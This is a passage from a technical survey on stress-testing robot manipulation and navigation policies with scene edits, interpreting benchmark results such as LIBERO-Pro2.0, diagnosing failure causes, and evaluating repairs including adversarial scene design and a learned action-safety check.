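where *f*ᵢ is 1 if trial *i* failed and 0 otherwise. A failure with the cup behind the bowl has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and any other failure has a weight of 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. The estimate is (45 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96)/100, or about 3.8%. More than half of it comes from the single failure in an ordinary arrangement, so more trials there would improve the estimate most.

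*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* combines a search with an unbiased estimate of this kind. In simulated driving and humanoid control, it found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours, while standard testing took days. The correction requires knowing *p*(*e*), which is easy in a simulator that generates its own scenes. For a home, someone has to observe how often the cup ends up behind the bowl. The correction doesn't help against an attacker, because the attacker decides how often the bad arrangement occurs.

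### When the search finds nothing

If the robot succeeds in 1,000 independent trials, each with a randomly drawn layout, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate over such layouts is below about 0.3%. A robot that makes one trip a day could still fail about once a year. The tester also learns very little about the worst case, because 1,000 trials cover less than 1% of the 125,000 layouts in the example house.

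When a directed search finds no failure, the result is harder to interpret, because the search may have been weak. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers looked robust against weak attacks but got almost nothing right under stronger ones. They also point out that no amount of testing can guarantee correct behaviour. A formal proof can, but in 2019 proof methods had trouble with large networks, and most work on adversarial examples dealt with small changes to images. A proof limited to those changes wouldn't cover a scene edit such as moving a sofa.

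A tester can at least measure how good her search is by running it on a robot with a known fault, much as Wang and colleagues tested their scenes on faulty policies. For example, she might set the robot to ignore obstacles on its left. If the search doesn't find that fault in 1,000 trials, its failure to find one in the unmodified robot is little evidence that the robot has none.

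## Comparing edits and locating the cause of failure

A search can show that a robot fails when the butter moves, but not whether moving the butter lowers its performance more than repainting the table does, or what went wrong inside the robot. A tester has to run all three families of edit on the same policy to compare them. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, published in October 2026, does this for 17 policies. It also interrupts some runs to help find the cause of a failure.

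### One benchmark for all three families

The benchmark starts from the 40 tasks in the four LIBERO suites and defines 42 changes, 22 made before the run and 20 during it. Its researchers reserved eight tasks for evaluation, two from each suite. The two Goal tasks are putting a bowl in the top drawer and putting the cream cheese on the bowl.

Every edit must leave the goal and the success rule unchanged. Objects must stay within reach without overlapping, and if something blocks the path, a complete collision-free route must remain. The researchers checked this in six rounds. Each time, they ran π0.5 twice on every edited task, watched the videos, and corrected or removed any tasks that broke these rules. This left 1,648 edited tasks, 335 of them for evaluation.

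Videos of π0.5 can't always show whether there is a way around an obstacle, because the policy may keep failing even when there is one. LingBot-VA's results show that there usually is, since it completed 78% to 100% of runs with a restricted path, depending on the suite, while every other policy nearly always failed in at least two of the four suites.

Only half of the 42 changes are clearly scene edits:

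| What changes | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | 15 | 6 |
| Lighting or camera exposure | 0 | 1 |
| Camera position or image quality | 3 | 3 |
| Timing or commands | 1 | 5 |
| The robot's pose, calibration or grasp | 2 | 4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1 | 1 |

The benchmark groups its changes differently, so its group names can mislead. Among changes during the run, the "environment" group consists of camera motion, loss of a camera, and a change in lighting or exposure.

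### Comparing families within one policy

These are success rates on the two Goal tasks after four edits made before the run:

| Policy | Object recoloured | Target moved | Two objects swapped | Path restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 73.3% | 61.7% | 6.7% |
| MolmoAct2 | 96.7% | 73.3% | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 100.0% | 56.7% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
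| LingBot-VA | 88.3% | 38.3% | 3.3% | 78.3% |

The new colour did not visibly harm π0.5's performance, the layout edits harmed it somewhat, and the restricted path stopped the model almost completely. Its scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 runs per edit. With that many runs, the gap between moving the target and swapping two objects could be due to chance, but the other gaps are too large to be explained that way.

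LingBot-VA has a different weakness. It usually got past the restricted path but almost never handled the swap. A tester who had seen only the other four policies might conclude that blocked paths are the hardest kind of edit, and would then look for LingBot-VA's problem in how it handles them.

The edits aren't matched in size, because ten centimetres of displacement and a change from red to green have no common unit. The table therefore compares these particular edits rather than the families in general. With only two tasks per suite, an average can also hide complete failure on one of them. When something occupied the place where the object had to go, eight of the 17 policies scored exactly 50.0% on the Goal tasks, most likely because they always completed one task and never the other.

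### Ordinary colours and optimised ones

π0.5's 96.7% after recolouring says little about how it would cope with an optimised texture, because a colour chosen without regard to the policy will usually miss the patterns that would mislead it. When Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 on simulated Goal tasks, random noise on the objects' surfaces raised its failure rate only from 2.0% to 5.5%, while an optimised texture raised it to 69.7%. The optimised texture did more damage than moving the target did in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, although the two studies used different sets of Goal tasks.

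Natural-looking patterns can make a robot fail. In *DMT-Attack*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to propose natural-looking textures, such as one for a tablecloth, ran the robot with them, and kept those that disrupted it. They then tested the selected textures from new starting states. Among runs that had succeeded with a plain surface, random natural textures caused 19.7% to fail on average, and the selected textures caused 57.9% to fail. For π0.5 on the Goal tasks, the figures were only 0.0% and 20.7%. The researchers put every texture in the same upper-left region of the image, so the test only approximates a real tablecloth.

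Their measure counts successes that turned into failures but not failures that turned into successes. OpenVLA-OFT, tested on the Object suite with a random natural texture, lost 6 of its 18 successes but gained 8 new ones, so its overall success rate rose from 60.0% to 66.7%. Reporting only the six losses would make a harmless texture look dangerous.

### What the averages mix together

On average, changes made before the run lowered the success rate by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, depending on the policy, and changes made during the run lowered it by 16.7 to 32.5 points. These averages include broken cameras and delayed commands as well as scene edits. For scene edits alone, some of the drops are larger and others smaller.

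Among the changes made before the run, those that don't edit the scene lower some policies' averages. π0.5 averages 66.7% over all 22 changes but 71.7% over the 15 scene edits. FastWAM loses the most of any policy, 41.8 points, mainly because it can't handle altered images or timing. On scene edits alone, it loses about 35 points, the same as OpenVLA-OFT.

During the run, all 17 policies did worse on the six clear scene edits than on all 20 changes together, so the combined average overstates how well they handle scene edits. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, averaged 42.8% on the scene edits and 64.6% overall.

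The mixture of changes also affects the rankings. FastWAM fell from second on unchanged tasks to joint tenth when changes were made before the run, while π0.5 rose from seventh to fourth. Since much of FastWAM's fall comes from camera and timing faults, someone choosing a robot for a home with reliable cameras should rank the policies on scene edits instead.

A policy's score on an edit made before the run also poorly predicts its score on the same type of edit made during the run. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the place to put the object moved beforehand, but in only 29.2% when it moved during the run. π0.5 did better when that place moved during the run (77%) than beforehand (64%), but worse when the target moved during the run (50%) than beforehand (73%). The benchmark sets the distance and direction of each move separately for each task, so these pairs may differ in more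 than timing.

### Combined edits

Homes rarely change one thing at a time. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* therefore tested 20 combinations on five policies, and some did far more harm than their parts. These are results for π0.5:

| Combination | Scene edits only? | Each alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object or container reshaped, object recoloured | Yes | 70.0%, 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Object or container reshaped, arm and gripper out of step | No | 70.0%, 83.8% | 12.1% |
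| Object or container reshaped, new table texture, arm and gripper out of step | No | 70.0%, 94.2%, 83.8% | 12.9% |
| Target dropped elsewhere, instruction reworded | No | 65.3%, 94.2% | 17.5% |
| Object resized, new table texture | Yes | 80.8%, 94.2% | 80.8% |
| Destination occupied, arm displaced | No | 19.8%, 78.3% | 73.8% |

If the effects in the first row had multiplied, π0.5 would have succeeded about 65% of the time. These results are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that robustness to single changes doesn't carry over to combinations, though the conclusion may be true.

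All five policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on the first three combinations, close to one in eight. There are eight tasks, so it looks as if one stayed easy and the other seven became almost impossible. Those seven may actually have been unsolvable. Eight tasks with 42 single changes make 336 cases, so the 335 reviewed evaluation tasks can't include the combinations, and the paper describes no separate review of the combinations.

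The last row is stranger because all five policies did much better with both disturbances (60.0% to 80.8%) than with the occupied destination alone (15.3% to 21.4%), though displacing the arm shouldn't help a robot whose destination is occupied. The obstruction probably had a different position or timing in the combined test. A tester can rule this out by loading the combined setup and switching off one change at a time. She should also check feasibility, which *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) requires of any test that combines several changes.

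Fei and colleagues' finding that most pairs of changes cause extra loss is more convincing, though it rests on overall success rates. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) instead followed individual starting states, testing 400 combinations of task and starting state with each of six changes separately and then with all six together. Only one of the six, lighting, is a scene edit. The others affect the camera, image quality, starting pose, movement and wording.

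This design reveals two kinds of unexpected result. In an "emergent failure", the robot succeeds with each change alone but fails when they occur together. In a "compensated success", it fails with at least one change alone but succeeds with all of them together. For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.5% of cases were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. The rates of success with every change alone and with all of them together therefore differed by only 0.25 percentage points, even though the two results differed in more than a quarter of cases.

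If a policy acts partly at random, a rerun could produce similar switches. Sawada and Kasahara retested three such policies with a new random seed, and the two rates moved by less than three points. This shows that the rates are stable, but chance alone could also make them stable. OpenVLA-OFT isn't one of the three, so its result is easier to interpret. A tester can use the same design for scene edits by moving the cup, dimming the lamp, and then doing both, with each test run from the same starting states.

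### Freezing the camera image

Once an edit reliably causes failure, the tester can interrupt the run to find out why. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does this with five policies and all 20 changes made during the run. Its first intervention freezes the camera image just before the disturbance, for about an eighth of the length of a normal run. Since freezing does harm of its own, the researchers also froze the image in undisturbed runs. This gives four success rates:

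| Policy and disturbance | Undisturbed, live | Undisturbed, frozen | Disturbed, live | Disturbed, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, target dropped elsewhere | 93.3% | 88.1% | 65.3% | 19.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, target moved | 97.1% | 45.6% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, obstacle on the path | 93.3% | 85.6% | 21.1% | 41.3% |
| Cosmos Policy, obstacle on the path | 97.5% | 82.5% | 9.0% | 50.0% |

In the first row, freezing had little effect on undisturbed runs but eliminated most of π0.5's successes after the drop, so the policy was using new images to find the object.

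The benchmark summarises the four rates in one number:

*G* = (disturbed live − disturbed frozen) − (undisturbed live − undisturbed frozen)

For OpenVLA-OFT with a moved target, *G* is (5.4 − 0.0) − (97.1 − 45.6), or −46.1 points. The paper points out that this doesn't mean new images were useless. Without a disturbance, freezing the images cut success from 97.1% to 45.6%. With the target moved, the policy succeeded only 5.4% of the time even with new images, so freezing them could lower success by at most 5.4 points. The four separate rates are more informative than *G* because they show this limit.

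The length of the freeze also matters. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) froze the images from one camera and compared the robot's movement commands with normal ones. With the wrist camera frozen, the commands pointed in almost the same direction as usual for the first 20 steps, but by steps 50 to 79 they had almost no relation to the normal ones. A short freeze therefore tests what the robot does without information about the disturbance, while a long one is a serious fault in itself. A long freeze can also be dangerous, so it seems best to try this test in simulation first. With the main camera frozen from the start, π0.5 exceeded a joint's speed limit in 85.3% of one set of simulated runs, and never did so with normal images.

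Cosmos Policy's result with the obstacle is the hardest to explain, because it did far better with frozen images than with live ones. Three of the other four policies also improved, so the cause is probably not specific to one model. Perhaps an unfamiliar object in the images disrupts the policy even when the object isn't in the robot's way. The obstacle may also have been gone by the time live images returned, since its duration depends on the task. Or the live and frozen runs may have used different setups, since the live scores match the benchmark's main results and may come from a separate batch of runs.

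A simulator can separate the effect of seeing the obstacle from the effect of hitting it. Suh and colleagues hid selected objects from one camera without changing how the objects behaved physically. A tester can do one set of runs with the obstacle solid but hidden from every camera, and another with it visible but unable to block anything. If Cosmos Policy fails only when it sees the obstacle, its perception needs attention, and if it fails only when the obstacle is solid, the robot is colliding with it.

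### Changing how often the robot looks

To test whether planning in chunks makes policies react too late, the researchers varied how many planned movements each policy carried out before taking a new image. Across five kinds of disturbance, average success was 21.6% when the policies carried out the whole plan first, 24.1% when they carried out half of it and 19.2% when they carried out about an eighth.

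Looking more often helped FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, which plan 32 and 16 movements ahead, but Anchor-Align, which plans only eight, did better when it looked less often. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a consistent benefit from looking more often. Its policies started from states that real failures had produced, such as a bowl knocked out of place, and were less likely to recover as the number of movements between looks rose from 4 to 32.

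The two findings may be compatible. At the shortest setting in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, three of the five policies observed the scene again after every movement, which is outside the range that the recovery study tested. Stopping that often may make a policy hesitate or contradict its previous plan. The tester should therefore also run each setting without a disturbance, and compare settings by the number of movements between observations rather than the fraction of the plan executed.

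### Pausing, replaying and resetting

Three further interventions begin after the disturbance. The robot can pause, replay the movements from an undisturbed run, or return its arm to where it was before. The table shows how each intervention affected π0.5, which succeeded in 93.3% of undisturbed runs. The last two disturbances in the table aren't scene edits, but their causes are known, so they help show what each intervention can detect.

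| Disturbance | Carry on | Pause | Replay | Reset arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 50.4% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.4% |
| Obstacle on the path | 21.1% | 91.3% | 16.9% | 20.6% |
| Target briefly hidden | 92.9% | 90.6% | 98.8% | 91.9% |
| Camera moved | 16.3% | 93.1% | 98.8% | 15.0% |
| Arm displaced | 78.3% | 89.4% | 11.9% | 96.3% |

Pausing raised the average success of four policies by 18.9 to 28.1 points, but it may be a less effective remedy than this suggests. The scores after a pause hardly depend on the disturbance. Across ten different disturbances, including a moving camera and lost commands, each of the five policies had exactly the same score under all ten. This would happen if the disturbance ended before the robot started moving again, or never took effect.

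The moved-target result also suggests that the disturbance ended during the pause. The policy reached the moved target only half the time, but with a pause, its success rose to the undisturbed level. Pausing should have helped little if the target had stayed in its new place. To find out whether pausing itself helps, the tester has to keep the disturbance in place until the end of the run and pause for the same length of time. Otherwise, the robot may succeed just by waiting for the disturbance to end, and the test may not show whether it can cope with a changed room.

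After a pause, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was about 49% for most disturbances, close to its score in undisturbed runs with a frozen image. Interruptions seem to harm this policy with or without a disturbance, so its tests should start with another control, a pause in an undisturbed run.

Replaying old movements ignores the new images, so it is a poor fix for failures but helps locate their cause. When the camera moved, the replay succeeded in 98.8% of runs, which shows that the objects were still in place and that π0.5 failed because of the changed camera view. When the target moved, the replay never succeeded because the task required different movements.

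When Cosmos Policy's usual movements were replayed with the obstacle present, they succeeded in only 15.0% of runs, compared with 99.4% when something briefly hid the target. The obstacle therefore usually blocked these movements, so the sight of it can't fully explain the policy's 50.0% success rate with frozen images. After a pause, the policy succeeded in 98.1% of runs. An obstacle that disappears after a while would fit both results, but only a record of when it left could confirm this.

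Resetting the arm tests whether the robot has ended up in a bad position. The reset raised π0.5's success rate from 78.3% to 96.3% when the disturbance had displaced the arm, but made almost no difference when the target had moved.

### Changing the policy instead of the scene

The tester can also save the exact state of a failed run and let another policy continue from it. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) did this with two versions of a policy, one of which received no information about the arm's position. From states saved just before failed grasps, the version with this information succeeded 94.4% of the time, and the version without it succeeded 5.6% of the time. The states were therefore recoverable, and the missing information caused the failures. If the policy that takes over after a scene edit succeeds, the task was still possible from that point.

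A policy may also encode the right information without acting on it, as π0.5 often did with moved targets. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines policies that keep going to their original target after the instruction names another one. Changing the instruction still altered the movements the policies were preparing internally. The paper also trains simple classifiers to identify the requested target from the policies' internal signals. A tester could do the same with the position of a moved cup. If a classifier can recover the cup's new position from those signals but the arm still goes to the old one, a better camera probably won't help.

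The way a robot fails can narrow the search for a cause before any of these tests are run. In real-robot trials, *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that policies with similar success rates could fail differently, though all of them repeated actions and had unstable grasps. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) sorted failed tasks into four types. In one type, the policy reached the right target but moved the wrong distance or with the wrong force. A person's one-sentence correction, converted into a small adjustment of the movement, could fix this type but not the other three, in which the policy lacked a target or a plan.

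A missing object can reveal that a robot is repeating a learned sequence of actions. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a robot that had to put a lemon and a mangosteen in a basket. When the mangosteen was missing, the robot put the lemon in the basket, then closed its gripper on the empty spot where the mangosteen should have been.

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so each test in the table below is meant to distinguish the most likely cause from the main alternative.

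| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes where the target used to be | A learned link to the usual place | Swap the target with another object |
| The arm reaches the right object but stops short or pushes too hard | Misjudged distance or force | Add a small fixed correction to the movement |
| The robot picks up a look-alike | Poor recognition, or a habit of reaching for that spot | Put both objects in unfamiliar places |
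| The robot finishes one step, then grasps at nothing | A learned sequence of steps | Complete the first step for it before the run |
| The robot does better with a frozen image | The sight of the edit upsets it, or the edit ends during the freeze | Hide the edit from the camera and record when it ends |
| Replayed movements work but the policy fails | A problem with what it sees | Freeze or restore one camera at a time |
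| A pause restores success | The disturbance has ended | Pause with the disturbance still in force |
| Resetting the arm restores success | An awkward arm position | Start an unedited run from that position |
| The robot repeats a failed action | It doesn't register the failure, or can't plan another action | Tell it why the action failed |
| Each edit alone is harmless but both together cause failure | The effects combine, or the task has become impossible | Have a person steer the robot through the combined scene |

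## Repairing a robot that failed and testing it again

A diagnosis usually leaves a choice of repairs. If the robot in the example house gets stuck at a locked door, its developers can train it in houses with locked doors, have a program invent difficult houses for it to train in, redesign the model, or add a second program that checks each action before the robot takes it. These repairs have different costs, and each can introduce a new fault:

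| Repair | Main cost | New fault to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Train on edited scenes | Demonstrations of each kind of edit | Needless detours in unedited scenes |
| Train against an adversary that designs scenes | A fast simulator and a huge number of trials | Skill in strange scenes but not in ordinary ones |
| Change the model's structure | A redesign and new training | Reliance on something new, such as a fixed camera |
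| Add a check before actions | A second model running during every task | Refusal of harmless actions |

Collecting demonstrations can take a lot of work. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* collected 30 for each of 1,313 edited training tasks, or 39,390 in all, from human operators, a language-model agent and π0.5.

### What to retest

Whatever the repair, the tester needs three scores:

1. **The original scenes.** Suppose the developers train the robot with the living-room door locked, and it learns to go through the bedroom every time. It will still reach the kitchen in the unedited house, but it will walk 11 m instead of 7 m. The tester therefore has to compare path lengths as well as success rates.
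2. **New instances of the repaired edit.** These could be other locked doors in other houses. The door that exposed the fault no longer counts, because the robot has trained on it.
3. **Kinds of edit never used in training.** A sofa across the doorway or a fridge in another room shows whether the robot has become better at coping with change or has only learned about locks.

Small losses on the original scenes are easy to miss. Reliably detecting a fall from 72% to 65% takes about 690 trials of each version, by the calculation used earlier for comparing two policies.

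A repaired robot has often trained for longer than the original, and the extra training alone may improve it. For a fair comparison, the tester can give another copy of the original the same amount of extra training on unedited scenes. If she found the fault with a worst-case search, she should also run a new search on the repaired robot, because its worst layout may have changed.

### Training on blocked routes

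Hong and colleagues tried two repairs on the navigation agents that had failed on their blocked routes. They first added blocked routes to the last stage of training. They then developed ObVLN, which introduces the blocked routes gradually and gives the agent's map placeholders for places it can't reach. These are the results for DUET, the agent that keeps a map, in unfamiliar buildings:

| Training | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks | Open routes | Distance on open routes |
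|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open routes only | 44% | 31% | 23% | 72% | 16.7 m |
| Open and blocked routes | 65% | 63% | 60% | 65% | 25.0 m |
| ObVLN | 67% | 65% | 63% | 72% | 17.1 m |

The first repair worked on blocked routes, but on open routes it made DUET walk about 50% further and succeed less often. Retesting only on blocked routes would not have revealed this. The researchers think the agent had learned to take detours even when nothing was in the way.

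ObVLN starts training with open routes only, then raises the share of blocked routes to half over the first 20,000 of 100,000 steps. The balance between the two kinds seems to matter more than the gradual start. The full dataset has about 16 blocked routes for every open one, and training DUET on random samples from it gave a success rate of 66.8% on open routes. A fixed half-and-half mixture gave 70.9%, and the gradual increase gave 72.3%. Developers who want a simple repair could therefore get most of the benefit from a fixed, even mixture.

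When the agent finds its way blocked, it marks a placeholder on its map, an imaginary point 3 m beyond the obstacle, and looks for a way round. If it later sees an obstruction from a spot close to both the placeholder and the place where it first met the block, it assumes that it has reached the far side and joins that spot to the placeholder. This links the detour to the route in the instruction.

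With three blocks, placeholders raised DUET's success rate from 56.3% to 63.1%. An idealised version that knew the true position of each unreachable place scored 66.2%, so the estimated positions gave about two-thirds of the possible gain. HAMT has no map, so it can't use placeholders. With one block, its success rate rose from 34% to 49% with the simple mixture and to 51% with ObVLN.

DUET still became slightly less efficient on open routes with ObVLN. Its SPL fell from 60% to 57%, although its success rate stayed the same. Hong and colleagues also chose the version of each model that did best in the same unfamiliar buildings whose results they report, which probably makes all the scores slightly too high. The tests cover the original scenes and new instances of the edit, but the same generator produced the blocks for training and testing. The tests therefore don't show whether DUET would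 cope better with other changes, such as rearranged furniture.

### Training on edited tabletop tasks

The *LIBERO-Pro2.0* researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on five kinds of change, each made both before and during the run. They used 800 demonstrations with changes and 800 ordinary ones. To limit the cost, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They then tested it on the benchmark's eight evaluation tasks:

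| Change | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Destination moved | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Obstacle on the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Camera shifted | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Arm's pose changed | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

The demonstrations with scene edits didn't include the evaluation tasks, but the ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 LIBERO tasks. This training therefore included the evaluation tasks, but only in their unedited form.

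More than two-thirds of the average improvement came from tasks with an obstacle. After the repair, π0.5 did about as well on these tasks as it had on unchanged tasks before the repair (93.3%). The arm may have learned to avoid obstacles in general, or it may have learned one new habit, such as lifting objects higher, that is enough for most obstacles in this benchmark. Placing an obstacle higher up would help show which explanation is right.

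The repair did much less for moved objects. The gain of 2.1 percentage points for a moved destination could easily be chance. Results for moved targets improved by 6.9 points, so the training evidently didn't remove most of π0.5's difficulty with new positions. The camera result was still poor. The researchers suggest that learning transfers better when the constraints of the task stay the same than when the robot has to relearn how images relate to movements.

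The published comparison covers only the five kinds of edit used in training. It doesn't include unchanged tasks or new kinds of edit, so it doesn't show whether the arm now avoids obstacles that aren't there or whether practice with obstacles helps with anything else.

A comparison between two versions of OpenVLA-OFT gives some evidence on transfer. One version trained jointly on the four ordinary LIBERO suites. The other, OpenVLA-OFT+, trained on data from LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark by Fei and colleagues. On *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the two had nearly identical results:

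| Condition | Jointly trained version | OpenVLA-OFT+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged tasks | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Changes before the run | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Changes during the run | 64.3% | 63.8% |

Training on one set of edits seems to have given no overall benefit on another, even though some edits in the two sets share names. On the two Goal tasks, both versions scored 0.0% when the camera had shifted and when the arm started in a new pose, although LIBERO-Plus varies camera position and starting pose. With unrelated objects added, OpenVLA-OFT+ scored 55.0% and the other version scored 80.0%.

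These scores alone can't show why the training didn't help. OpenVLA-OFT+ may have learned to handle the particular changes in LIBERO-Plus without learning anything more general, or it may have learned little from them. Scores for both versions on new LIBERO-Plus scenes would distinguish these cases, which is one reason to test a repaired robot on new examples of the edits it was trained on, as well as on unfamiliar kinds. The averages also include delayed commands and other faults, and there is no obvious reason why training on scene edits would fix those.

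### Training against an adversary

Developers can let a program design scenes while the robot is learning, rather than choose the edits themselves. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) trains a second robot in the same scenes to keep the program from making them impossible.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* describes the method as a game with three players. The protagonist is the robot that the developers want to improve, the antagonist is the second robot, and the adversary builds the scenes. Both robots try to score as highly as they can. In a scene θ, the adversary receives the difference between their scores, known as regret:

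regret(θ) = *V*(antagonist, θ) − *V*(protagonist, θ)

Here *V* is a robot's expected score. Suppose reaching the kitchen is worth 1 point, and only the antagonist has learned to take detours:

| House | Antagonist | Protagonist | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No door locked | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One kitchen door locked | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both kitchen doors locked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary earns no reward for a house that is too easy or impossible. It earns the most when the antagonist robot can complete the task and the protagonist robot can't, because the antagonist's success proves that the task is solvable. Once the protagonist learns to complete the task, the reward for that house drops to zero and the adversary has to find a new difficulty.

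Because the antagonist is only a stand-in for the best possible robot, the adversary gets no reward for a solvable house where both robots fail. The adversary can also exploit accidental differences between the robots. In a car-racing simulator, PAIRED began to produce simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy tracks.

The replay-guided method needs no second robot. It generates scenes at random, estimates the regret in each and stores those with the highest estimates. In some episodes, the agent tries a new scene only so that the program can estimate its regret, and in the rest it trains on a stored scene. One way to estimate regret is to subtract the score the agent now expects in a scene from the best score it has ever achieved there. An impossible maze gets a low estimate because the agent's best score is zero. A solvable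 maze that the agent has never completed gets a low estimate for the same reason, so this way of estimating regret probably favours scenes the agent can already solve some of the time.

In simulated mazes, agents trained with the replay method for well under 250 million steps did better than agents trained with PAIRED for 3 billion. The researchers also trained agents on generated racing tracks and tested them on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. Replaying difficult random tracks worked better than training on random tracks without selection. Adding replay to PAIRED helped a lot, but the combination still did worse than training on unselected random tracks. Developers could therefore start with random scenes and keep the useful ones before building a learned adversary.

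Random generation may work less well in a furnished house, which has many more possible arrangements than a maze. The number of steps is also far too large for a real robot, since 250 million steps at one per second would take nearly eight years.

In theory, the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the scene designer can do better by changing strategy alone. But the theory doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. It also covers only scenes the designer can build, so training against a designer that can only place walls won't prepare a robot for a repainted cup.

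### Changing the model's structure

More training may not help if the model's design makes it prone to linking the wrong things. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* tries to prevent this with a policy called w²VLA, in which one part marks where the named object appears in the camera image and a separate part encodes the skill, such as "rotate".

The researchers tested this on a real arm with pairs of objects. During training, the robot learned one skill with each object, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back. In the test, they swapped the skills between the two objects. w²VLA scored 91.7% and π0.5 scored 38.2% on a scale that gave credit for choosing the right object, performing the right movement and completing the task. π0.5 usually went to the right object but repeated the movement it had learned with it.

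The new structure also made the policy depend heavily on the camera's position. On LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera cut w²VLA's success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%. The researchers explain that the policy had learned to convert a location in the image into an arm movement, which works only from the original view. They suggest using three-dimensional positions instead.

The policy's fall to 67.3% after layout edits is harder to explain. Some LIBERO objects don't look like what they are called (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box), so the researchers supplied the objects' outlines from the simulator. Failure to recognise the target therefore can't explain most of the drop. The arm may struggle to reach unfamiliar positions or may collide with added objects, and better recognition wouldn't fix either problem.

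In *DIVA*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a smaller change to OpenVLA-OFT. Their module scores each patch of the camera image for relevance, based on the instruction and the image, then weakens the signal from patches with low scores. It keeps those patches because an object that the instruction doesn't mention may still be in the way. Weakening the image too much lowered success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, from 98.0% with the setting they chose to 96.0% with the strongest setting.

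On LIBERO-Plus, the module raised the overall score from 69.6% to 72.6% without any training on edited scenes:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | With DIVA |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 92.6% |
| Background | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Camera position | 56.4% | 62.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9% | 33.7% |

The three-point improvement was consistent but small, and the policy still failed in about two-thirds of trials when the arm started in a new pose. This makes sense, since learning to ignore irrelevant parts of an image doesn't teach a policy to move the arm from an unfamiliar position. Feng and colleagues trained a comparison model for the same number of steps but report its results only on ordinary LIBERO tasks. The LIBERO-Plus comparison uses the published OpenVLA-OFT model, so differences in training may explain part of the improvement.

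On a real arm, the version with DIVA completed more trials than OpenVLA-OFT in every combination of task and condition, including with extra objects and a new tabletop. The tests didn't include hidden dangers, such as a heavy object resting on the target. That case would be useful to test because nothing in the instruction indicates to the module that the object is relevant.

### Checking an action before the robot takes it

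A robot can be repaired without changing its policy by adding a separate check on its actions. For EnvTrap, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, to predict whether a proposed action would cause harm. Each training example paired a camera image and a description of an action with a label ("safe" or "hazardous") and a sentence about the outcome. If the model predicts harm, it blocks the action and triggers replanning.

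In simulation, this lowered the hazard rate of the five action policies by 76.3 percentage points on average, or about 77 without the doubtful RT-2 results. The module also made the policies less successful in safe scenes:

| Policy | Hazard rate, without → with module | Hazard rate on new templates, with module | Safe-scene success, without → with module |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0% → 10.0% | 10.7% | 81.4% → 77.1% |
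| π0 | 92.9% → 4.3% | 5.7% | 95.7% → 86.4% |
| RT-2 | 81.4% → 8.6% | 9.3% | 84.3% → 80.0% |
| ACT | 84.3% → 7.9% | 8.6% | 85.7% → 82.1% |
| RDT | 78.6% → 5.0% | 5.7% | 88.6% → 84.3% |

The module had not trained on the new templates, but they belonged to the same seven families of hazard. A harder test used the two hazards from GPT-5, which had not seen EnvTrap's categories or training data. In one, opening a drawer made an object fall, and in the other, a door hit something as it swung. The module reduced accidents from 101 to 29 in 120 trials, but the remaining hazard rate of 24% was about three times the average on the new templates. Successes in the safe scenes fell from 76 to 67. The test was only partly new, because EnvTrap already includes doors that hit things.

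Liu and colleagues also compared the module with three other ways of making a system consider the consequences of its actions, all with the same computing budget:

| Method | Fall in hazard rate | Safe-scene success |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.0 points | 79.0% |
| Self-critique | 55.7 points | 81.3% |
| Looking ahead and reranking actions | 59.7 points | 81.0% |
| Trained module | 76.3 points | 82.0% |

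The module prevented more accidents than the alternatives, but the differences in safe-scene success are within the variation between runs. In a separate comparison, the same vision-language model without this training had a hazard rate of 25.7% and a safe-scene success rate of 58.6%, so it evidently blocked many harmless actions. A safety prompt improved these figures to 20.3% and 67.2%. A policy trained on defensive subtasks, with no separate check, had a hazard rate of 49.3% and a safe-scene success rate of 37.9%. Both results are poor, though different demonstrations might improve them.

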